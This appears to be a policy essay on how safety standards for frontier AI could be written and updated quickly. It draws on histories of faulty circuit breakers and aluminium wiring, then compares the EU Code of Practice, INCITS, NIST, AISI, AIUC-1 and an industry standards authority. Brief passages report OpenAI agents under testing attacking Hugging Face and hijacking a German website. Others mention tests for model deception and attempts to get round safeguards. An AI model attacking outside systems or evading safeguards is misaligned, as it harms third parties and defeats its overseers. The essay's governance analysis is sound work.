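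### Circuit breakers with a false mark

A circuit breaker cuts the power when a circuit carries too much current, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric, a New Jersey company, sold Stab-Lok breakers with the Underwriters Laboratories mark. Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought the company in 1979. In July 1980, Reliance announced that it had told the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a possible defect in some of the breakers (Reliance Electric, 1980).

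Reliance later admitted in a 1982 securities filing that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval "through the use of deceptive and improper practices", according to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). Electricians took UL's mark to mean that the breakers were sound, but UL had relied on evidence that Federal Pacific knew was false.

The commission's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests, which check whether a breaker holds its rated current and trips in time during an overload. Reliance answered that the breakers would trip at most overloads unless somebody had abused them. It said the current at the few levels where they might not trip was too weak to heat household wiring dangerously. Reliance also gave the commission its own test data and disputed the staff's hypotheses, according to a federal appeals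 court opinion on Justia.

On December 30, 1982, an engineer, Jesse Aronstein, submitted a report on failure rates under a contract with the commission. Friedman's *Federal Pacific Stab Lok Breakers* reproduces the report. Nine weeks later the commission closed the investigation. CPSC (1983) explained that the commission could neither accept nor refute Reliance's argument, and that finding out would cost several million dollars from a total annual budget of $34 million. The commission also knew of other hazards it had to deal with.

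The decision is understandable, but the announcement was easy to misread. It said that the data did not establish a serious risk, and a homeowner or estate agent could take that to mean the breakers were safe. The commission had never decided whether they were, so in 2011, 28 years later, it added a note asking people to read the announcement carefully.

A New Jersey court eventually found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud in testing and labelling its Stab-Lok breakers, according to an engineer's report in InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels 2024* (2024). A timeline on an electricians' forum, *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, says that the company offered in 1981 to replace or modify some breakers, mostly commercial and industrial models, but made no offer for homes. Legal Reader reported that millions of homes still had Stab-Lok breakers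 in 2018.

The amendment process could not have done much here, because UL's standard was already strict enough to reject the breakers. The checks that UL's mark relied on had failed, and afterwards nobody with the power to order a repair was willing to pay for the evidence. UL could withdraw its mark, but that would affect only later sales.

The commission also wanted proof that failing the UL tests made the breakers dangerous. It was much tougher on hoverboards in 2016, when it treated any board that did not meet UL's requirements as defective. Hoverboards were visibly catching fire, though. A breaker that will not trip does no harm until the circuit overloads, and the resulting fire may destroy the evidence.

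Later reforms were modest. In 1996 the CPSC complained that there was no current, widely accepted code for judging old wiring, and it promoted a new NFPA code that listed about 50 dangerous conditions an inspector could see. But a breaker that will not trip looks the same as a working one, so an inspector would have to recognise the brand and know its history.

### Aluminium wiring

CPSC staff were still holding meetings about Federal Pacific breakers in March 2008 (*Log of Meeting*, 2008).

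Copper became scarce and expensive in the mid-1960s, so builders began to wire houses with aluminium, which the electrical code permitted and electricity companies had long used for their own lines. Problems arose at the joints because manufacturers had designed household sockets and switches for copper. By the early 1970s, at least 1.5 million homes had aluminium wiring connected to such fittings, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979).

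Copper wire usually stays tight under a screw, but aluminium slowly gives way under pressure, and its surface quickly forms an oxide that barely conducts electricity. The National Bureau of Standards' *Aluminum Branch Circuit Wiring in Residences* (1975) describes how an aluminium joint could loosen over a year. The pressure on the wire relaxes during the winter. In summer, the current drawn by an air conditioner heats the joint, and the metal gives way faster. When the weather cools and the load stops, the wire may be loose. Oxide then builds up in the gap, which raises the resistance and makes the joint run hotter the next time it carries the load.

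Householders were reporting hot sockets and flickering lights by the late 1960s. UL adopted a new standard for aluminium wire in 1970 and one for sockets and switches in 1972. The new standards addressed the hazard in new houses within a few years of the reports, which was quicker than the response to many of the hazards described earlier.

New rules could not help existing houses with aluminium wiring. In April 1974 two people died in a fire in Hampton Bays, New York, which officials traced to an overheated aluminium joint at a wall socket. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had begun work only the year before, held hearings that spring. It later invited anyone to offer to draft a mandatory federal standard. In October 1977 it sued 26 manufacturers to make them warn the public and permanently repair the houses.

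The manufacturers replied that the commission had power only over "consumer products" and that house wiring did not qualify. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit largely agreed with the manufacturers, though it sent the case back to the lower court. Congress had not given the commission power over housing, so the commission could demand repairs only if people customarily bought wiring systems separately from houses, which the judges thought unlikely. The commission's 2011 guide advised homeowners to hire an electrician.

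The best-known estimate of the danger, given in CPSC's guide *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), is that homes built before 1972 with aluminium wiring are 55 times more likely than homes with copper wiring to have at least one socket connection that reaches "Fire Hazard Conditions". The figure comes from a national survey by the Franklin Research Institute for the commission. A connection met that description if the screws holding the cover plate reached 149°C, the socket gave off sparks, or material around it was charred.

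The survey did not measure how often these houses burn down, so the number does not mean, as people often assume, that they are 55 times more likely to do so. A connection can stay hot for years without starting a fire. The survey also left out joints elsewhere in the house, which can fail too, and it produced no information on aluminium-wired homes built after 1972. Still, it was an advance, because the National Bureau of Standards' *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use* had concluded in 1975 that the available data could not show how much riskier aluminium was than copper.

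The repair advice also changed. In 1974 the bureau's engineers had "very little doubt" that fitting the new type of socket would make an old house safer. The commission's 2011 guide says that these sockets work better than the old ones, but that some failed in laboratory tests with the old aluminium wire, and it calls them at best an incomplete repair. The only permanent repairs it recommends are replacing all the wire with copper or joining short copper ends to the aluminium with one of two special connectors. The preferred connector requires a trained electrician and a tool that squeezes the joint with more than 10,000 pounds of force.

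New standards thus leave an old risk in place for decades. According to the American Society of Home Inspectors' *Residential Electrical System Aging Research Project*, a commission study from the 1980s found that homes more than 40 years old had a disproportionate share of electrical fires, partly because builders had followed looser codes. All the houses wired with aluminium before 1972 are now more than 50 years old.

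### What an AI code would inherit

An AI code with the NFPA's procedure would avoid the delay that Martin's department could impose, because the committee would have to answer every proposal. It could still have the other problem at Grenfell, where the people who held the worst test results kept them private. AI developers run most tests of unreleased models themselves, and outsiders can't propose a rule about a danger they have never heard of. An open cycle would therefore need a duty to report alarming results to the committee, including those from developers' own tests.

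Certificates have a related weakness, because a developer could commission the same evaluation from several laboratories and publish only the best result, much as Celotex relied on its second test. The British remedy of giving the regulator a full testing history would suit AI quite well because computers can log every run automatically. But developers also run thousands of informal tests during training, too many for a regulator to review. One workable rule would require developers to register every test by an outside laboratory before it starts and to report the result whatever it is.

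The mistake about fire tests on complete walls would be easy to repeat with AI models. Suppose a laboratory tests a model with its developer's filters in place and certifies that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. If the developer then publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and the certificate no longer applies to what many of them are running. A certificate for a downloadable model would have to be based on tests without filters, done after testers have made a serious attempt to retrain the model for misuse.

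The case of Federal Pacific's breakers suggests that when a certified product fails a later test, its maker should pay for the further testing. The code could suspend the certificate at once and leave the developer to show that the failure is harmless. Developers would object that a suspension could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars over a trivial fault. They would sometimes be right, so the code would need a fast appeal. But a developer can afford the extra tests far more easily than a small agency can, and the suspension would give it a strong reason to finish them quickly.

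Models already in use are like wiring already in the wall. Those that run on their developers' own computers are easier to regulate, because an AI safety code could give developers a fixed number of days to make them comply with a new rule. This would harm some customers, such as a hospital whose software depends on one version of a model, so developers would need to have a tested replacement ready.

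A model that people have downloaded is in some ways harder to correct than aluminium wiring. Wiring stays in one house, and its owner has good reason to want it fixed. Anyone can copy a model unnoticed, and a person who downloaded it to write malicious software will not install a safer version. Warnings and corrected versions would help with accidents, since most businesses would gladly replace a model that leaks patients' records, but they would do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Most users will probably switch to better models much sooner than a homeowner rewires a house, but the old model's dangerous abilities remain available to anyone who kept a copy.

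The aluminium repairs suggest a partial answer. The special connectors leave the wire in the wall and protect the place where it does damage. Similarly, if a downloaded model turns out to be very good at breaking into a certain kind of software, the software's maintainers can fix the flaws it exploits. If a model can help design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders more carefully. A code for developers would not bind these maintainers or companies, so the body that runs it would need a way to warn them promptly and tell them what to fix.

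Someone also has to pay for such repairs. The commission tried to make 26 companies pay years after they had sold the wire, but was limited by a law that Congress had not written with house wiring in mind. A code could require a developer to set money aside or buy insurance before it publishes a model's weights. This would be much easier to enforce than a later repair order, because the developer would still need permission to release the model.

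## Consensus standards written for frontier AI so far

Several organisations are already writing safety rules for frontier models, and a new code would have to build on their work or compete with it. The table compares the main efforts as of early December 2026. INCITS is an American body that writes computing standards, NIST is the federal standards institute, and AIUC is an insurance start-up.

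| Effort | Who drafts | Who may take part | How the text changes | How often | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x | An INCITS committee | Industry, government, academia, civil society | Committee votes and public comment under ANSI's rules | Review within five years | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, for the EU's AI Office | Nearly 1,000 participants who applied | The AI Office opens a review | No fixed interval | Voluntary, but an accepted way to comply with the AI Act |
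| European harmonised standards | A CEN-CENELEC committee | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies vote | Review within five years | Presumption of conformity once the Commission lists them |
| NIST zero drafts | NIST staff | Anyone, by sending comments | A private standards body takes over the text | Comment rounds before the handover | None |
| UK best practice | AI Security Institute, with developers and others | The institute's partners | Formal standards may later take it up | – | Voluntary |
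| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Experts whom AIUC consults | AIUC issues a new version | Quarterly | Demand from customers and insurers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | – | – | Agreement among members |

AIUC-1 has by far the shortest revision cycle, but a single company controls the text. The INCITS project has the most open procedure, though ANSI announced the project only in June 2026.

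### The American framework

ANSI accredits the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which must therefore meet the same requirements on openness, balance and written answers to objectors that apply to the electrical code. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the new framework will cover risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, including advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS has invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write it.

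ANSI gave no date for a first draft or a vote. The "x" in INCITS 594202x is presumably a placeholder for the year of publication. Under ANSI's default rule, the committee has five years after publication to revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard. INCITS could instead use continuous maintenance, which seems the obvious choice for frontier models.

A risk management framework is usually less strict than the electrical code. It lists the steps a company must take, such as identifying hazards and testing for them, but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. An electrical code written this way would require an electrician to assess the risk of shock in a bathroom but not to install a ground-fault interrupter. INCITS may write something stricter, but if it doesn't, a developer could follow every step and still release a model that most of the committee considered dangerous.

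Developers update their safety frameworks more regularly than sponsors update older standards for managing AI risk, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025).

The leading developers are well placed to shape the new text. ANSI's announcement quoted two people, including Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the developers support. ANSI also chose Meserole to moderate a July session on the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum's members know these risks best, so it makes sense to include them. But ANSI's balance rule limits only their share of the votes, so a committee can start from a developers' draft without breaking the rule.

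### Europe's code and its late standards

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

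Work began on September 30, 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and gave participants two to four weeks to respond to each. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The whole process took little more than nine months, far less time than an edition of the electrical code takes.

The Code was drafted quickly partly because participants could comment but not vote. The chairs decided what to change and did not have to answer each objector in writing. A thousand people gave advice on the Code, but it is not a consensus code in ANSI's sense, because no committee of differing interests had to approve it.

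The second draft required every developer of a highly capable model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third, the chairs moved this to a list of further risks for developers to consider, which angered civil rights groups. Developers still had to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The chairs also dropped many of the detailed performance indicators and cut the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text.

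Narrowing the list made the Code more like developers' own frameworks, which concentrate on catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published frameworks and also draws on guidance from the Code. But three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the Code's chairs kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list.

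A developer can refuse to sign. Meta did, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though the legal duties still apply to both.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate", particularly as formal standards appear. The Office can therefore reopen the text whenever it sees a need, which could be quicker than waiting for a fixed date. But it could also do nothing for years, since no outsider has a right to put an amendment to a vote. The Code's one regular deadline applies to the companies, each of which must reassess its own safety framework at least every 12 months.

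Formal European standards have been much slower. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, but their committee missed the deadline. Even if the standards were finished, they would do little for frontier models, since most concern other uses of AI.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that the late standards could skip their final formal vote if national bodies had approved them at the previous stage. They also let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. Both steps save time by reducing the number of people who can object. In November the Commission proposed also postponing the legal duties, to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

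Under that proposal, the duties could begin earlier if the standards were ready earlier. This arrangement is dangerous for any AI code, because a company that disliked the law could delay it by working slowly in committee. A statute can avoid the problem by setting a date on which the government's own interim rules apply if the committee has not finished.

### Drafts and guidance from governments

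NIST is trying to shorten the drafting stage, which takes up most of the electrical code's cycle. Since 2025 its staff have been writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that anyone may comment on. NIST then plans to give each text to a private standards body, which can start by amending it instead of writing a draft from scratch.

One zero draft covers testing AI systems. Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote to NIST that September asking for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. The Forum argued that testers know what to check in a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because it accepts one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. A frontier model accepts almost anything, and nobody can list all its dangerous abilities in advance. The Forum suggested an appendix for such models and wanted NIST to contribute the result to the international committee for AI standards.

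Some of the Forum's other requests would improve any code. It asked NIST to distinguish tests of a bare model from tests of a finished system with its filters in place, which matters a great deal once a developer publishes the weights. It also wanted virologists and other specialists involved in tests of biological risk.

The Frontier Model Forum also asked that tests often measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This request deserves more suspicion. The comparison is sensible if the other tools are search engines and textbooks, but if they include rival models, the first company to release a dangerous model makes the next one look harmless. A committee with outside members might well accept the principle and insist on a fixed baseline.

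In Britain, the prime minister promised in September 2026 to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The government's plan appeared the next month in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wants to work out good technical practice with developers and others, and some of that practice could later go into formal standards. It argues that existing practices have fallen behind, especially because risks now arise during development, before release. For example, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

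The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it can check at least some of what developers tell it. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". That probably makes developers more willing to share problems, and it lets the institute publish advice without waiting for a vote, but developers can ignore advice they find expensive to follow.

Governments have also started to agree on how to test AI models. A network of ten members, including the institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A certification scheme would need guidance like this to make laboratories' results comparable.

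Some recent documents with "principles" in the title are much further from a code. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a conference organisation, drafted them. The principles commit the signatories to a human-centred approach to AI, which an inspector would have trouble checking.

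### A standard from an insurer

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also owns AIUC-1, a standard for such agents, and reissues it every quarter. No law requires an AIUC-1 certificate, so demand for one comes from customers who want some assurance before giving an agent access to their data.

Other organisations have begun to reinforce that demand. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, let companies with an AIUC-1 certificate display the AIUC-1 mark in a registry that buyers of cloud services already consult (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants joined AIUC to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI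 Assurance Certification*).

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the larger plan. Trout works at AIUC, and the co-authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse everything in it. The paper takes Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent and calls for someone to maintain similarly prescriptive standards for agents. Insurers would consider a good audit when deciding whether to offer cover, and might eventually refuse customers without one.

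Trout and colleagues also explain why an insurer would want a standard that changes quickly. Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but frontier AI changes too fast for old claims to predict next year's losses well. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use test results in place of some of the missing history. Unlike a developer's trade association, an insurer would then have a financial reason to keep the test current, because it will misprice its policies if it relies on an obsolete one.

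AIUC's interests still differ from the public's, because it needs customers and a very strict standard would leave it with few. An outsider who thinks the standard has missed a hazard can write to the company but can't demand a vote. AIUC could add a consensus process later, as UL did for hoverboards, and still keep its quarterly revisions if an outside committee confirmed or rejected each change afterwards.

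AIUC-1 also has a narrower purpose than a code for frontier models. It helps a company decide whether an AI agent is likely to leak customers' records or promise them false refunds. Trout and colleagues treat biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control separately. They suggest purpose-built arrangements for these risks, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with governments covering part of the largest losses. An ordinary insurance market would not by itself produce a strict standard for such risks.

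### Hassabis's proposal

A self-regulatory organisation is a different kind of private body from a code committee. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives it three main features: companies in the industry have to join, the industry pays for it, and a government agency can direct it or veto its actions. FINRA, for instance, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

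In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and the body would keep updating them as models improved. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

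Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. It could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, the government would make them compulsory, and a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States. The requirement would also cover foreign and open models, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

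Hassabis suggests updating the tests "perhaps quarterly to start". The staff would replace any test that had become too easy. They would consult the developers about tests at first and later write held-out tests, which developers never see and so can't train their models to pass.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, three rivals praised the plan: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Their support would make such a body easier to set up, but it is little evidence of how strict the body would be, because companies are more likely to praise a regulator they expect to understand their business.

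The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not provide for public proposals, public comment or appeals by outsiders. A hospital that noticed that every test ignored attacks on medical equipment would have to persuade the staff or a board member to take up the issue.

The thresholds determine which companies must follow the rules and bear the costs. Hassabis would let the new body set them. Thomas would have the supervising agency set them, because established companies would be tempted to choose thresholds that suit themselves. Thomas would first apply the rules to any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and later replace that crude measure with tests of capability. Leaving the thresholds to the agency seems better, because a private body can choose good tests of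 hacking skill without also deciding which of its members' competitors must take them.

### The authority that three companies are planning

By mid-September 2026, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, as it confirmed in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also proposed linked national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. Three days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first detailed account of the new body. The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

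*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's Chinese summary of the news, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

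The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. These details could be quite valuable to auditors working under the vague September accord.

The working group had not settled who could join, and its members disagreed about whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's AI centre, which some members thought had too few resources. 李 reports that members did not expect the authority to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but that it would set the benchmarks that could bring them in later. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no say in the rules.

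The names under discussion suggest that the companies want the authority to look independent. They included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, science adviser to President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders would help, but the central issue in the home builders' dispute with the International Code Council was the written powers of committees and directors. The companies have not said what powers these leaders would have.

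The companies modeled their planned organization on FINRA, but it would have neither agency supervision nor legally required membership, two of the three features that Thomas describes. For now, it would be closer to a trade association with auditors. A member that disliked a ruling could resign, and an outsider who thought a rule too weak would have no agency to complain to.

The government might still add the missing parts. In early October the White House set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Vinh Nguyen, who had earlier proposed keeping company money out of standard-setting, responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Nguyen accepted that self-regulation can be effective but argued that safety and public trust also require government involvement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms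 to disclose how they use AI* that by late October Jay Clayton's task force was shaping Washington's relationship with developers. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and so has experience overseeing a self-regulatory body.

### A code, a members' body or an agency

Under a consensus code, foreign companies, open-model developers and victims of earlier break-ins could all help write the rule against connecting test machines to the internet if it affected them. The rule would bind nobody until a government, customer or insurer required it.

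In the kind of supervised self-regulatory organisation Thomas recommends, technical staff would draft the rule, the board would vote on it, and the supervising agency would approve or reject it. Members would elect some of the board, but independent governors would hold the majority, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. Foreign developers would have to follow the rule but would have no vote, and companies that deploy open-weight models would be bound by the supervisor's rules without being members. In return, the rule would have the force of law, and the organisation could send examiners to check whether the machines were disconnected.

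The two arrangements also keep their rules current in different ways. A code reopens on a fixed three-year cycle, regardless of who is in power or whether its committee wants to change anything. Thomas warns that a self-regulatory organisation left alone would serve its own interests best by writing one adequate set of rules and stopping. To prevent this, the supervisor could demand a new rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation failed to produce a good one. That could work faster than the code's cycle, but only if the supervisor notices new hazards and wants to act.

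Thomas also proposes a clever source of funding, a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding. A code body could use the same source if Congress authorised it, and could then pay outside experts to sit on its committees.

The third possibility is that a federal agency would write the rule itself, after public notice and comment. Anyone may petition a federal agency for a rule and challenge the final version in court. The usual complaint about agency rulemaking is delay, as with OSHA's rule on ground faults at construction sites.

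According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block model releases from the day it opens. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory later. Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies.

The difference between Amodei and Hassabis matters most in the early period. Under voluntary review, a developer in a close race could decline to submit its model, or could release it despite a bad result. That would put pressure on its more careful rivals to do the same. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February for no longer promising to pause alone. Blocking power would remove that pressure at once, at least for models released in the United States. Under Hassabis's gradual approach, the tests would have a record before anyone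 lost billions of dollars because of them, which is a serious advantage given how uncertain many of today's tests are.

Thomas makes two objections to relying on an agency alone. The first is that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Congress could change the law, but it has never given a direct regulator all the freedoms that a self-regulatory organisation has. The second is that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so an agency's view of what is dangerous might change after every election. A private board whose members the president cannot remove would be steadier.

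The second objection also applies without a dedicated agency, because the government has already blocked models without one. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model it had released, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains in a blueprint that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Political interference is therefore possible under any of these arrangements, but a statute with published criteria would at least give developers a basis for appeal.

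Aviation also shows that an agency can become dependent on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator short of engineers would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

The FAA relies on a private nonprofit, RTCA, for some of its technical requirements. It accepts an RTCA standard as one way for manufacturers to show that flight software is reliable enough. An AI agency could use a consensus code in the same way and still decide for itself whether to block a model. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. An open committee could write those standards as a consensus code, which the agency would approve or reject.

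## Whether the cycle could run fast enough for frontier AI

An agency that relied on a consensus code could enforce only the text a committee had already finished. Before that text can cover a new hazard, someone has to notice the hazard, the next deadline for proposals has to arrive, and the committee has to write a rule and vote on it. A government then has to adopt the revised code.

### Adding up the delays

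The AI incidents of 2026 took from about a week to four months to become public. The UK AI Security Institute detected a problem in one of its own tests on July 28, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and had disclosed it by August 6. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public didn't learn about it until September. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

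A hazard can be discovered at any point in a three-year cycle, so the average wait for the next deadline is about 18 months. Under the electrical code's last two timetables, drafting and voting take another 24 to 29 months, and a typical state takes 34 months to bring an edition into force. An emergency amendment skips the wait and takes three or four months. For a quarterly update, suppose a committee accepts proposals until the end of each quarter and spends the next quarter drafting, taking comments and voting.

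Adoption could be immediate for the two faster routes if customers enforce the code or a statute lets changes take effect at once. It could take six months if an agency reviews each change, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does for cribs. The table adds up the stages in months.

| Stage | Three-year cycle | Emergency amendment | Quarterly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | 0–4 | 0–4 | 0–4 |
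| Average wait for a deadline | 18 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Drafting and voting | 24–29 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Adoption | 34 | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Total | 76–85 | 3–14 | 4.5–14.5 |

The three-year cycle takes more than six years from start to finish. Adopting each edition on the crib model would cut that to about four years.

Frontier models change a lot in eight months. Between March and November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 100%, with the help of an adapted setup. Hacking skills improved at a similar pace. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small simulated network, finishing the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI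 Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. By December, two newer OpenAI models had beaten even AISI's hardest network.

Test scores do not translate directly into danger, and nobody was defending the networks used in these tests. The time downloadable models take to catch up with closed ones may be a better deadline for a code. When a closed model shows a new dangerous ability, its developer can add safeguards within days. Nobody can recall a downloadable model, so a rule about it has to be in force before a developer releases one with the same ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the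 gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but warned that this did not show whether downloadable models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

An amendment to a code therefore has to take effect within roughly three to seven months. An emergency amendment that takes effect as soon as it is issued would usually meet that deadline, and a quarterly update often would if someone reported the hazard promptly. If adoption takes six months, even the quickest emergency amendment would take nine months, which is too late. Shortening adoption to days therefore matters more for meeting the deadline than choosing between a quarterly update and an emergency amendment.

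### Specific rules go stale and general ones guide nobody

A committee could try to avoid constant revision by writing in general terms. According to Trout and colleagues, phrases such as "state of the art" last for years but give developers and auditors little guidance, while specific requirements need revising as fast as the technology changes.

Trout and colleagues compare how existing standards treat hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. AIUC-1, the insurance start-up's quarterly standard, prescribes safeguards such as filters that check answers against sources, and a product must pass outside tests to get a certificate. ISO 42001, an international management standard that probably changes about every five years, does not mention hallucinations. Under it, companies define and document their own checks, so an auditor can confirm little more than that the checks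 exist. Trout works for the company that owns AIUC-1, but the paper describes the standard as more rigid and burdensome than ISO 42001 and as "something of a moving target".

Thresholds become outdated especially fast. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set its threshold at 10^26. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computing power. Mueller and Yoo cite commentators who concluded that SB 1047's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect, though other analysts dispute the estimates of what DeepSeek spent.

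Ball, who proposed the safe harbour, adds that many thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models' weights almost weekly. Ball would regulate companies instead of models because companies last longer.

Some specific rules could stay the same as models change. A requirement to keep test machines off the internet, for example, would suit next year's models as well as this year's. The electrical code's numbers last for a similar reason. A ground-fault interrupter's tripping point depends on what current does to the human body, which does not change between editions. A passing score on a hacking test has no such fixed basis. An AI code could therefore safely leave its rules about procedures alone for a year or more, but it would have to keep replacing its tests and thresholds.

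### Are private bodies faster than governments?

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards adapt faster than regulation. An agency has to go through public comment, impact analyses and reviews by other agencies, and may have to repeat them to update a rule. Officials also learn of new developments late because they do not work in the laboratories where these happen. A standards body has fewer compulsory steps, and its members include people who build the technology. One of the paper's main examples is the AI Act, whose drafters had assumed that each AI system would serve a particular use and had to overhaul the text after ChatGPT appeared.

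This example does not show that private bodies work faster. The EU enacted the overhauled law in June 2024, about 19 months after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for the supporting standards in May 2023. Nearly three years after that request, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still listed the standards for risk management, quality management and cybersecurity with the prefix "prEN", which marks a European draft. The committee could not settle much until the law was final, but the experts appointed by the EU's AI Office wrote the whole Code of Practice in about nine months.

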